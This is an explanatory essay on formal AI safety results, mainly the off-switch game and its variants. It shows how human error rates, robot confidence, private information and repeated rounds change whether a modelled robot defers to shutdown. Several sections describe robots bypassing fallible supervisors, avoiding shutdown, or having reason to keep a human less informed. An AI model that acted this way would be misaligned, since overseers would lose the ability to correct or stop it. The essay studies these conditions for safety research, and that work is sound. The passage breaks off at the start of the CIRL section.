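# How small modelling assumptions reverse the conclusions of formal AI safety results

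## What does a formal safety result prove, and what counts as a small change to it?

Formal AI safety research uses mathematical models. Researchers describe a simplified agent in a simplified world, often with a simplified human, and then prove what the agent will do, for example that it defers to the human or that it seeks power. Several well-known conclusions depend on assumptions that look like details, such as how often people make mistakes or how a modeller counts the possible situations. Changing one of these assumptions can weaken a conclusion and sometimes reverse it.

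The results fall into four families. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human stop it, and proves that under certain conditions the robot does best by leaving the human free to stop it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments most goals favour keeping options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. The third family concerns corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. Its results range from constructions that fall short of corrigibility to the guarantees announced in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues,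 2021) shows when a reward-maximising agent gains by interfering with the process that produces the reward, and which designs remove that incentive.

### What the proof covers

A theorem in any of these families states that if the agent, the human and the world satisfy certain assumptions, then the agent behaves in a particular way. The proof shows that this behaviour follows from the assumptions, but no further algebra can show whether a real machine satisfies them.

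Even very solid proofs, such as those in software verification, depend on their assumptions. The developers of the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, have a computer-checked proof that its code does what its specification describes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as advertised. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions, which are "much more likely to cause problems". They also warn on the project's site that a proof establishes exactly what they stated, which may differ from what they meant. For example, the kernel's confidentiality proof shows that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model, but the model leaves out timing, so the proof does not rule out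 an attacker learning something from how long an operation takes.

The seL4 developers can at least check their assumptions against a finished system, which isn't possible for a theorem about future AI agents because those agents don't exist yet.

Alarming results have the same conditional form as reassuring ones. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that every faithful procedure for certifying general, self-modifying systems as safe leaves a gap. It treats whether any particular deployed system ever falls into that gap as an empirical question.

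Some assumptions are about what people want rather than about the AI. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers giving an AI the goal of being switched off, as a failsafe in case it turns out more capable than its makers expected. Ideally, one could prove that adding this goal to an otherwise careful design at least does no harm. Conitzer points out that this can't be proved in general, because an over-powerful AI that stays on might happen to do good. The proof needs the further premise that people want any AI with worrying capabilities shut down, even if this means missing a lucky outcome.

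### Utility, priors, policies and MDPs

The models share a small vocabulary, and one example can illustrate most of it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, takes the example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a personal AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how good it is for someone, here Alice. Not booking has utility 0. Rob does not know the utility of booking, but it has a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before receiving any evidence, which is spread evenly over every value from −40 to 60. The *expected utility* of booking is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For an even spread this is the midpoint, 10. This is more than 0, so if Rob maximises expected utility and has only these two options, it will book, even though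 it thinks there is a 40% chance that Alice would rather it had not. If the whole range were 11 points lower, from −51 to 49, the midpoint would be −1 and Rob would do nothing.

Decisions that unfold over time need a richer model, and the standard one is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

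Rob's errand can be modelled as a very small MDP. The states are "no room" and "room booked", and the actions are "try" and "wait". Each attempt succeeds eight times in ten, and reaching "room booked" gives a reward of 10. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, such as "try until there is a room, then stop". An *optimal* policy has the highest expected reward. If trying has no penalty, the example policy is optimal.

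Even this toy model has assumptions built in. The chance of success is still eight in ten after five failures, because the model doesn't record them. If the booking site locks customers out after three attempts, the two-state model is wrong, and the modeller has to include the number of failures in the state. Everitt and colleagues list the assumptions that anyone using an MDP accepts: time comes in steps, with a definite state and action at each one; the agent can freely choose its actions; the probabilities do not change over time; and the designer can assign rewards so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. They think most of these roughly match our ordinary view of agents and the universe, and they spend the paper questioning the assumption about rewards. How much the state includes depends on the task. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it may be the position of the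 dirt and the furniture, while for an agent acting in the wider world they suggest the state of the entire universe as understood in physics.

### Three kinds of assumption

No model is true in every detail, so a list of false assumptions is not yet an objection. It matters what each assumption is for. The most useful sorting comes from economics, where Milton Friedman had argued that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had run three kinds of assumption together:

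- *Negligibility assumptions* state that some factor has too little effect to matter.
- *Domain assumptions* limit where the theory applies.
- *Heuristic assumptions* simplify the development of the theory.

The same words can serve any of these purposes, and each calls for a different test. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, discusses Musgrave's own example, "assume that the budget is balanced". An economist may mean that a deficit would make no detectable difference, that the theory covers only countries with balanced budgets, or that she will add deficits later, once the simple case is clear.

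All three appear in AI safety. Everitt and colleagues rely on negligibility when they divide continuous time into very fine steps and judge that this should make little difference. Turner and colleagues state a domain when they write that their results "only apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs". They expect the key conclusions to generalise further, but that expectation is not part of the theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at one point assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, "to simplify our analysis". Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, calls this a *tractability assumption*, one that a theorist makes so that a problem can be solved. He finds that relaxing such assumptions has been an important source of progress in economics.

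The role of an assumption can also change. Newton at first treated the planets' pull on one another as too small to matter. Caamaño Alegre recounts that, as observations improved, this assumption became a first approximation on the way to a theory that included those pulls. That change was progress, but Musgrave worried about cases where criticism turns a negligibility assumption into a domain assumption and then into a mere heuristic, and nobody notices how much less the theory now covers.

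This could easily happen with the off-switch game. Its first theorem assumes a human who never errs about whether to stop the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a "strong assumption" and later relax it, so they use it as a heuristic assumption. Someone who cites the first theorem alone as grounds for trusting a real assistant is instead making a negligibility assumption, that human error is too rare to matter. That assumption needs evidence about people, which the theorem doesn't provide.

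### Reversals, lost guarantees, knife edges and thresholds

Suppose a robot can act at once or wait for its owner's answer. It waits whenever the answer is worth at least as much to it as what it loses by waiting. The answer is worth 5 and the robot loses nothing by waiting, so it waits. The table shows four changes to this model.

| Term | Meaning | The waiting robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal | The change makes the opposite verdict true in the model | Waiting costs 6, so the robot never waits |
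| Loss of guarantee | After the change, the verdict holds in some cases and fails in others | The cost varies between 4 and 6, so the robot waits on some days only |
| Threshold result | The verdict survives changes up to a size that one can calculate | The robot waits at any cost up to 5 |
| Knife-edge result | The verdict fails at any change, however small | The answer is worth 0, so the robot waits if waiting is free and at no other price |

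"Reversal" and "loss of guarantee" describe what remains of a conclusion after a change, while "threshold" and "knife-edge" describe how large the change must be to have that effect. A knife-edge result may therefore lose only its guarantee, and a threshold result may reverse completely once the change crosses the threshold.

Whether a small change overturns a result can also depend on how general the result is. The robot in the table still waits when the penalty for waiting is as high as 5. A more general result might claim that *every* robot waits if the answer is worth anything to it. This is true when waiting has no penalty, but a penalty of 0.01 makes it false, because some possible robot values the answer at less than 0.01. Any other penalty above zero also makes it false, even though each of these robots would tolerate some penalty. Neth criticises the off-switch theorem in this way.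 For one particular Rob, asking Alice stops being the best choice once her answers mislead more than about 1.2% of the time. But Neth can construct a similar example for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident, so the guarantee no longer holds for all robots once Alice makes any errors.

### What "small" can mean

The plainest small change is a small number, such as an error rate that goes from zero to one in a hundred.

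A change can also be a single added option. When Rob asks Alice in the off-switch game, it has to abide by her answer. Neth adds the option of hearing the answer and then choosing freely. If Alice's answers are always accurate, this makes no difference, since Rob would follow them anyway. But if 2% of them are misleading and Rob is already 90% sure that she wants the hotel, Rob can listen to her and will then book the hotel whatever she says. An agent can value information about what people want without being willing to obey them, but the original game leaves out that possibility.

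A small change can also leave the world the same and alter only its description. Suppose Rob's goal is unknown and every ranking of the final states is equally likely. With two final states, "no room" and "room", a room ranks first in half of the rankings. If a second modeller splits "room" into "room facing the street" and "room facing the courtyard", which is no less natural, some room ranks first in two thirds of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a related choice in their own work, where "most" gives equal weight to every rearrangement of a reward function, although designers may in practice be more likely to specify some than others.

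None of these measures how far a change takes the model from the world. Many results about the value of information assume that an agent is certain to update its beliefs by *conditionalization*, probability theory's exact rule for revising beliefs on new evidence. Moving from "certain" to "99.9% certain" is a change of one part in a thousand. But exact updating is computationally intractable in general, as Neth notes, so real machines will at best approximate it, and any non-zero chance of failing to update correctly creates some situation in which maximising expected utility means turning down free information. The assumption may therefore describe no machine that anyone can build, even though its numerical error is tiny. The seL4 list has a similar item. The proof assumes that no other device with direct access to memory misbehaves. A single faulty driver for such a device could overwrite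 the kernel, so the developers require formal verification of those drivers before the proof carries over.

Conversely, a change to the model that looks drastic to a mathematician may alter nothing that matters about the machine. Examples include replacing continuous time with discrete steps, or an infinite set of states with a very large finite one.

What counts as small also depends on the stakes. If Rob skips asking once in a thousand bookings, Alice occasionally gets a hotel she dislikes. Neth, borrowing again from Russell, imagines Rob considering a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Rob is fairly confident that people would approve and slightly unsure whether it would read their answer correctly, so it goes ahead without asking. Here even one failure in a thousand would be too many, because the change is permanent.

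## When does a machine that is unsure what we want let us switch it off?

The off-switch game has two players, a human and a robot whose only goal is to maximise that human's utility. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its utility, U, so it relies on a prior. The human knows U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot the first move and three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a utility of U.
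- It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch.

Because the two players share a goal, each entry in the table is the payoff to both.

| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
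| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to defer, Δ (delta), is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

E denotes expected value, and π(U) is the human's policy, the probability that she lets an action of utility U go ahead. The robot defers if Δ is positive and is indifferent if Δ is zero.

The robot's incentive to defer depends on how π(U) varies with U. If the switch stopped half of all actions at random, whether good or bad, deferring would be worth half of E[U]. That is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone. A human's decision is different because it carries information about whether the action is good.

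### A human who never errs

Theorem 1 covers a perfectly rational human, who allows an action exactly when its utility U is at least 0. For the robot, the expected utility of acting at once is G − L. G is the expected gain, which is the average of U when every harmful value counts as zero. L is the expected loss, which is the average size of the harm when every beneficial value counts as zero.

Deferring is worth G, because the human lets through all the gains and stops all the losses. That is L more than acting and G more than switching off, so Δ is the smaller of G and L. Δ can't be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives, which proves the first half of the theorem. The second half follows because, if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, G and L are both above zero and the robot strictly prefers to defer.

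Rob, an assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and his prior over the booking's value to her is uniform from −40 to 60. The expected gain G is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and the expected loss L is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Booking at once is worth 10 and asking is worth 18, so he asks. Neth also works through a more confident Rob, whose prior is uniform from −10 to 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks, but asking is better by only half a point.

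Only doubt about the sign of U matters here. A robot that is unsure whether the booking is worth 5 or 95, but sure that its value is positive, has an L of zero and gains nothing by asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information". The philosopher and statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof of that theorem in 1967. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper. The theorem is about an agent that can choose now or first learn something for free. Whatever it learns, it could still take the option that looks best now, and on average this would be worth exactly as much as choosing now. But it can also switch if the evidence favours another option. So learning first is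 worth at least as much as choosing now, and worth more if some possible evidence would change the choice.

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn more about what the human wants only from the human's decision whether to switch it off, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name as an important limitation. A robot with another source of evidence might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, therefore treats the lack of other sources as a separate condition for deference, alongside a robot with calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are rational enough to be informative. The robot must also know no more than the human does, because *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when the person it assists is perfectly rational.

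### How many mistakes can the robot tolerate?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should defer to everyone. Their example is a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be reckless, because the car has a clear objective and the toddler couldn't tell a fault from normal driving.

By their Corollary 1, when the robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose Rob knows that the hotel is worth 40 to Alice. If she is sure to approve, asking is worth 40, the same as booking, so Rob is indifferent and has no positive reason to ask. If she would mistakenly refuse one time in a hundred, asking is worth 39.6, so Rob books without asking. Any chance of a mistaken refusal, however small, has the same effect.

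For a robot with some doubt about the sign of U, the verdict survives a calculable amount of error. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε (epsilon), whether the hotel is good or bad for her. Asking then secures only a share 1 − ε of the gains and lets through a share ε of the losses:

value of asking = (1 − ε)G − εL

This is at least as good as acting, which is worth G − L, as long as ε is no more than L/(G + L). It is at least as good as doing nothing as long as ε is no more than G/(G + L). Rob needs both conditions, so the highest error rate at which it still asks is

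min(G, L) / (G + L)

The table applies this formula to four priors, each of them uniform.

| Rob's prior | G | L | Value of acting | Value of asking a faultless Alice | Highest tolerable error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −50 to 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 50% |
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 49 | 49.005 | about 0.01% |

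If Rob thinks Alice is as likely to dislike the hotel as to like it, it asks her unless her answer is no better than a coin toss. At 60% confidence that she would like it, Rob still asks as long as no more than almost one in three of her answers would be wrong. At 90%, the case Neth works through, it tolerates about one wrong answer in eighty, and at 99%, only about one in 10,000. This tolerance falls much faster than Rob's doubt because a more confident Rob expects bad bookings to be both rarer and less harmful.

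The off-switch result holds even at fairly high error rates when the robot is unsure, but it requires a much lower rate when the robot is confident, and no rate above zero is low enough for every robot.

Neth expects real error rates to be well above zero. A better microphone could keep Rob from mishearing Alice, but Alice might also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or have strategic reasons to give a misleading answer. Designers could try to build a robot that ignores these possibilities, but Neth thinks it would be very bad at any task that requires an accurate picture of human psychology, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. People are therefore unlikely to deploy such a robot for important work.

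### Errors that depend on the stakes

People seldom misjudge what matters most to them, so a constant error rate is a crude model of their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a *noisily rational* human, who errs mainly when little is at stake. She permits an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and β measures how erratic she is. At β = 10, she permits an action worth 50 more than 99% of the time, but an action worth 10 only 73% of the time. As β approaches zero she stops making mistakes, and as it grows her choices become close to random.

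They also assume that the robot's prior is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Theorem 2 then gives the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The term after the minus sign is the loss the robot would expect from corrections if they came at random. It is the probability of C multiplied by |μ|. C is a *correction*, the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own, either by stopping an action it was inclined to take or by allowing one it was inclined to drop. |μ| is the amount by which the robot expects its preferred option to beat the other.

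The robot weighs this against the value of the human's information. The slope of her policy, π′(U), measures how much more likely she is to permit an action when its utility rises by one unit. A steep slope means she distinguishes well between good and bad actions. The variance σ² measures how unsure the robot is, and so how much it can learn from her. If the average slope is negative, she tends to permit better actions less often, and the robot never defers.

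The proof uses a standard fact about bell curves, that E[U × f(U)] = μ × E[f(U)] + σ² × E[f′(U)] for any smooth function f. Replacing f with π gives the value of deferring, and subtracting the value of the better alternative gives the theorem. This works for any smooth policy, including one that makes the arithmetic easy, in which Alice judges her own utility with a random error that follows a bell curve and permits whatever seems to her better than nothing. The table shows the results for this policy when Rob's mean is 10.

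| Rob's standard deviation | Standard deviation of Alice's error | Value of her information | Cost of interruptions | Δ | Rob's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 2.39 | 1.86 | +0.54 | Ask |
| 10 | 10 | 2.20 | 2.40 | −0.20 | Book |
| 20 | 10 | 6.46 | 3.27 | +3.18 | Ask |

Rob stops deferring to Alice if her error doubles, and defers again if Rob's uncertainty also doubles. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of making the robot more uncertain in a version of the game where it receives a noisy observation of the customer's preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

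### Other models of human error

The bell curve and the noisily rational human were assumed to make the mathematics tractable, so it matters whether the conclusions hold without them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions. Its human is rational with some probability and otherwise "anti-rational", choosing whatever is worse for her. Later authors have called this artificial, but the human in this game has only two choices, so any mistake she makes, whatever its cause, is a choice of the worse one.

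Their analysis allows one error rate for good actions and another for bad ones. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average benefit if it is, the average harm if it isn't, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. (Two of the printed formulas contain misprints, but the steps of the proofs give the right versions.) Asking beats acting when

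(share of bad actions she stops) × L > (share of good actions she wrongly stops) × G

With a single error rate, this gives the threshold L/(G + L) again. With two rates, it also shows which mistakes discourage the robot from asking. In the earlier example, Rob's prior runs from −10 to 90. If Alice approves every hotel, including the bad ones, Rob gains and loses nothing by asking, since he would have booked anyway. If she catches every bad hotel but also refuses 2% of the good ones, asking loses 0.81 on average and saves only 0.5, so Rob goes ahead without her. A confident robot therefore has most reason to bypass an over-cautious supervisor, even though that kind might seem the safest. If the robot leans towards doing nothing, careless approvals deter it from asking instead.

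The five numbers suffice only if mistakes are as common when the stakes are large as when they are small, so Wängberg and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they present it as valid for any belief and any pattern of irrationality. Suppose Alice answers by coin toss whenever the hotel's utility to her lies between −2 and 2, and otherwise always answers correctly. With the same prior, she errs 2% of the time, which is above the 1.2% threshold. But these mistakes reduce the value of asking by only 0.02 points, to 40.48, so Rob still asks. The same robot can therefore ask one person and not another, even if both have the same overall error rate.

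The robot in these models has a prior but doesn't learn from anything the human did beforehand. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add that step. In their version the human first sends a message, which is a set of her past choices, for instance between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these choices, considers a new recipe, and either imposes it, drops it or defers. If she makes random errors in comparing recipes, the results match those of the original game:

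| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the amounts of error and uncertainty |

The tie in the top left breaks against deferring as soon as a question costs anything.

Benavoli and colleagues also model another kind of imperfect human, who can't tell two options apart when their utilities are close but never confuses options that are further apart. Corollary 1 has much less force for this kind of human. Even for a robot that is certain of her utility, deferring is worse than the alternatives only when the two options are too close for her to tell apart. The knife-edge result therefore comes partly from assuming that a fallible person might get any choice wrong, however obvious.

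In 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated taste and 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that worked from a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, as the theory predicts. Three methods that tracked uncertainty, two of them fairly rough approximations, led to similar decisions. The authors conclude that designers shouldn't rely on models that output only a point estimate, as ordinary neural networks do. The simulations support tracking uncertainty as a necessary condition for deference, but they can't show that it is sufficient, since an uncertain robot facing a fallible human may or may not defer.

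People may also seem to make errors because they are forced to choose one option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone with two aims that she can't reduce to one, such as comfort and economy. When she has to pick between a comfortable hotel and a cheap one, she weighs the aims slightly differently each time and sometimes reverses her choice. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat these reversals as errors, although they aren't, and if it is certain of that function, it will never defer to her. The paper points out that developers usually collect preference data for language models by making people choose one of two answers in the same way.

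Their repair lets her say that the options are incomparable and lets the robot reason with several utilities at once. If she is otherwise rational, deferring is then never *dominated*, meaning that no alternative is clearly better. This is weaker than "always optimal", because the robot may be unable to rank its options. The robot's safety depends partly on the assumption that it takes no action in such cases.

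### Listening without obeying

A robot that declines to defer may still be willing to listen. At an error rate of 2%, the confident Rob values deferring at 39.68 and listening at 40, the same as booking at once, because it books whatever Alice says. After a "no", Rob thinks it about 84% likely that she really dislikes the hotel. It still books because it expects a booking to leave her only 5 worse off if she dislikes the hotel and 45 better off if she likes it.

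None of this conflicts with Good's theorem, which concerns agents that learn and then choose from the same options as before. An agent that defers gives up the option of overruling the answer. It also does not matter that the evidence is unreliable, because *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to agents who update on uncertain evidence.

Neth's other route to a robot that doesn't defer is through agents that would refuse even to listen. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions of Good's theorem and the work that showed how each can fail. One condition is that the agent's actions don't affect how likely the possible states of the world are. Good also assumes that learning changes only the agent's beliefs. Neth notes that a proposal from Rob might change what Alice wants, but sets this problem aside to focus on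 how the agent decides.

An agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do. Suppose a hotel is worth 10 to Alice with probability 75% and −10 otherwise. Rob scores a plan by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Booking now scores −10 + 0.75² × 20 = 1.25. Rob could first look at a free hint about Alice's taste, which is negative for 10% of the hotels she would like and 20% of those she would dislike. After a negative hint, Rob's confidence that she would like the hotel would fall to 60% and it would cancel. The plan to look first therefore leads to −10 with probability 20%, 0 with probability 12.5% and 10 with probability 67.5%, for a score of about 0.96. Rob therefore prefers to book without looking. An agent that maximised ordinary expected utility would be indifferent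 to looking, because it would book whatever the hint showed.

A reviewer suggested to Neth that if such agents are dangerous, developers could just not build them. Neth agrees that this is reasonable, but replies that many of us are sensitive to risk and may want our machines to be cautious in the same way, so ruling out such caution has a drawback.

A similar problem arises for agents with *imprecise probabilities*, which assign an event a range of probabilities instead of a single number. This seems sensible when evidence is thin. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to these agents under plausible decision rules, but the result depends on how an agent handles a sequence of choices, and the problem may disappear if the agent can settle on a whole plan in advance. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) proves that perfect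 information never has negative value for an agent that compares complete plans by their worst expected value. So whether imprecision makes a robot avoid evidence depends on whether the model assumes the robot can commit to a plan.

Neth's remaining case is an agent that doubts its own reasoning. Suppose Alice never errs, but Rob thinks there is a small chance that it will draw the opposite conclusion from her answer and act on it. The arithmetic is the same as in the case where Alice makes mistakes. With a prior from −10 to 90, Rob would rather not hear the answer if that chance is above 1.2%. A well-built machine is unlikely to have such a serious fault, but exact updating is too hard to compute in general. Neth adds that an advanced agent would realise that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong. Some self-doubt would then be rational, and Good's guarantee would no longer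 apply to the agent.

### Should a machine obey someone who is mistaken?

One can accept all of this mathematics and still deny that there is a problem. If Alice is often wrong about hotels and Rob is usually right, she is better off when Rob doesn't ask her.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this case formally in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a human repeatedly gives orders, and the robot uses them to infer what she wants. They prove that the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. With any other human, a robot that acts on its inference does at least as well on average in every round as one that always obeys, and sometimes better. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. More erratic humans eventually gained more from this,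 but the gain took longer because their orders were harder to learn from. In their example, a self-driving car should yield to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

In the model, a robot that bypasses an unreliable supervisor is doing what it was built to do, and the human benefits on average. Milli and colleagues still want robots to err on the side of obedience for now, because their proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the human, and real models will be wrong in places.

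Neth makes the same criticism. Whether Rob's reasons for not asking look fine or terrible from the outside depends on how sensible its prior is. The threshold min(G, L)/(G + L) depends only on Rob's beliefs, so a mistaken prior changes it even if Alice's error rate stays the same. Suppose the accurate prior runs from −40 to 60, but Rob has the confident prior from −10 to 90, and Alice errs 5% of the time. By the accurate prior, asking her is worth 16.7 and booking at once is worth 10. Rob books without asking because it calculates that it should tolerate an error rate of only 1.2%, when the correct figure is 31%.

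The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down exactly what people want, since a robot that was unsure would let them correct it. But if people can make mistakes, whether the robot allows correction depends on its prior about what they want. Neth sees no reason to think that a good prior is easier to write down than a good reward function.

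## What if the machine knows things we do not, or has to ask more than once?

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, they interact only once, and asking a question does not reduce the payoff. Researchers have since changed each of these assumptions. In most of their models, the human is still perfectly rational, meaning she makes the best choice she can with the information she has.

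### An assistant that has read the code

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. The machine can still act, switch itself off or wait for the human's decision, and both still receive the same payoff. The paper looks for the *optimal policy pair*, the combination of one policy for each player that earns the highest average payoff.

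Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but her assistant doesn't. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy or modern, but the user doesn't. Legacy code works only on version 1.0, and modern code works only on version 2.0. The four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table shows the payoff from running it.

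| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. The user then learns nothing about the code from being asked, so she has to go by averages. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses, which earns 0. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. Each version occurs half the time, so always asking earns (0 + 2)/2 = 1 on average.

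Her answers are right for modern code but always wrong for legacy code. She refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it would work, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. She reasons correctly but lacks a fact that the assistant has. With legacy code, the assistant earns 1 on average by running it without asking and loses 0.5 on average by asking. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the four equally likely payoffs are 3, −1, 0 and 5. Their average is 7/4, which is higher than any other pair of policies achieves.

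Garber and colleagues also prove that this can't happen when the machine's observations are *redundant*, meaning that they add nothing about the state of the world to what the human has already observed. In that case there is always an optimal policy pair in which the machine asks every time. The human doesn't have to know everything, as long as the machine has no relevant information that she lacks. The original off-switch game is a special case. Likewise, if the human's observations are redundant, the machine never needs to ask.

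Whether a small gap in the user's knowledge matters depends on the payoffs. Suppose she recognises the type of code with probability r, and the assistant can't tell when she does. Always asking yields 2 when she recognises it and 1 when she doesn't, or 1 + r on average. Running legacy code unasked still yields 7/4, so the assistant asks about everything only if she recognises the code at least three times in four. But if a harmless failure lowers the payoff by 0.01 instead of 1, she has to recognise it about 99.7% of the time, and shrinking that loss further brings the figure arbitrarily close to 100%. So this particular game has a threshold below 100%, but a guarantee covering all games of this kind holds only if the user has no such gap, just as it held only if she made no errors.

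### Better information, fewer questions

If the assistant could tell the user what type of code it has, always asking would earn 2, the most possible in this game. Garber and colleagues show that the obvious remedies short of such complete communication can each make the machine ask less: informing the human better, giving the machine less private information, or letting the two exchange a few messages.

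Another example shows the effect of making the human better informed. The operating system has three equally likely versions, and there are two new types of code, A and B. Again, only the assistant sees the type of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user sees only the first digit of her version number. If it is a 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average and she refuses. If it is a 2, she approves. The assistant does best by asking about everything, which earns 1. With type A code, her refusals block a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and a loss of 2 on version 1.1, so they help on balance.

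If the user can see the whole version number, she starts to approve code on version 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average, and refuses only on version 1.0. These decisions are right for type B code, but refusing type A code on version 1.0 blocks a gain. The assistant therefore runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. The extra information raises the average payoff to 4/3, but the user loses her say over type A code. If the assistant had kept asking about everything, the payoff would have been 7/6.

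A less informed machine can also ask less. In another example, a bug-fixing assistant can see how many bugs a program has but doesn't know whether the programmer is a novice or an expert. Its fixes always help a novice. For an expert, they are worth −4 if there are few bugs, −1 if there are some and +2 if there are many. An assistant that can distinguish all three cases asks unless there are many bugs. One that can't tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few, because the −1 and the +2 average to a gain.

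Limited communication has an even odder effect. Garber and colleagues describe a machine with three possible observations. If it can't send messages, it always asks. If it can choose between two messages, it may ask only in situations that the modeller can make as rare as she likes. With three messages it can report everything it sees, and it can go back to always asking. (With the payoffs they print, always asking ties for best in the two-message case, but a small increase in one payoff breaks the tie against it.)

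A machine that asks for permission less often may switch itself off rather than act without permission. In one example, the human can send the machine a one-bit message, and the machine sometimes acts without asking. Taking the message away makes it ask less often, but it then switches itself off whenever it doesn't ask.

All these results assume that the two players coordinate perfectly, including that the human can work out what the machine's question implies. Garber and colleagues therefore also model a human who ignores what the question reveals. Giving her better information can still make the machine ask less, and it can now also reduce the payoff. In one game the average payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she learns more, so a machine that controlled what she saw would have a reason to keep her less informed.

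### A hundred rounds instead of one

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave change other assumptions of the off-switch game one at a time. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the wider class of games in which a machine shares a human's utility function but doesn't know what it is. Researchers now often call these *assistance games*.

The robot has two possible actions, *a* (worth −1) and *b* (worth 1), but it knows neither value. The game lasts 100 rounds. In each round the robot can act, propose an action, do nothing or shut down for good. The human can tell it to shut down but can't force it to.

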